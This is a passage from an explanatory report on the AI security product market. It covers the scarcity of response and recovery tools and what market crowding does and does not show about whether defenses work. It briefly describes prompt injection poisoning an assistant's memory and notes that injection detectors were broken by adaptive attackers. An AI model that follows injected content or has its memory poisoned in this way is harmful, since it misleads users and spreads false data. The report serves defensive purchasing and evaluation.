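Only nine products in the catalog help a company respond to an attack on an AI asset, and two help it recover. Zeltser and Yu searched specifically for more but mostly found announcements, promises of future features, and general recovery tools with an AI label.

Zeltser gives two examples of products related to recovery: Hirundo's machine unlearning, which is meant to remove unwanted information or behavior from a trained model, and Rubrik's Agent Cloud, which reverses an agent's actions. Neither is described as cleaning a poisoned memory. If Maya's assistant had saved a false address for Harlow and copied it into other notes, her company would probably have to trace those notes itself.

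Part of the shortage arises because the catalog leaves out general-purpose tools. For runtime data, Zeltser and Yu list ending a session and isolating a document source as responses, and restoring and re-indexing a vector database as recovery. An ordinary backup tool can do some of this. In three of the grid's sixteen response and recovery cells, the matrix lists only a generic measure, such as restoring a platform.

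The boundary between protection and response is also unclear. Stopping a suspicious tool call is protection, but if the guardrail then shuts down the agent, that is arguably response. Prompt Security's directory describes "kill switches" from one vendor and automatic containment from another, so a looser definition of response might include more than nine products.

Low demand for recovery tools may be another cause. Companies know of few confirmed injection incidents, and a manager can more easily justify buying a filter that prevents attacks than a tool for cleaning up after attacks that have not happened. This explanation is an inference, but if it is right, companies would be least prepared for the attacks that get through. Zeltser advises them to prepare their staff and written procedures, and to use the recovery tools they already have.

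### What crowding says about effectiveness

A crowded market shows that many companies expect their products to sell, but it is much weaker evidence that the products work, because buyers can rarely tell whether they do. If a company installs a filter and sees no incidents for a year, the filter may have stopped every attack, nobody may have attacked, or a theft may have gone unnoticed.

Sales are slightly better evidence, since customers can test a product before paying and cancel it later. *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth* (Alspach, 2026) reports that surging demand for AI security helped the company beat expectations in its latest quarter. But customers may also buy a product because an auditor or a board expects them to have one.

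A high acquisition price doesn't show that a product can withstand an adaptive attacker either. Protect AI sold for $650 million, but its injection detector was among the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke. The company also sold other products, so the detector accounted for only part of the price.

Buyers and vendors may not agree on what these products should do. Zeltser quotes the security writer Frank Wang, who says the industry has not "fully figured out what guardrails we should be enforcing". In *AI Security Market Report*, Berthoty (2025) blames widespread confusion about uses and good practice on a marketing frenzy funded by venture capital.

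Product counts also leave out some of the strongest defenses. A developer can reduce the risk without buying anything by removing an assistant's ability to email outsiders, and the resistance a model acquires in training is part of the model, not a separate product. Some products do enforce fixed limits. For example, aggrete can stop an agent from sending data out after it has read untrusted content, much as Meta's Rule of Two recommends. Prompt Security lists aggrete under gateways and governance, not guardrails.

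Zeltser recommends choosing a few vendors and testing them in the buyer's environment. Maya's company would run each filter on real contracts and supplier emails to count false alarms, then give a skilled tester time to find ways around it. The company should also ask which prompts the vendor receives and what the assistant does if the vendor's service goes down.
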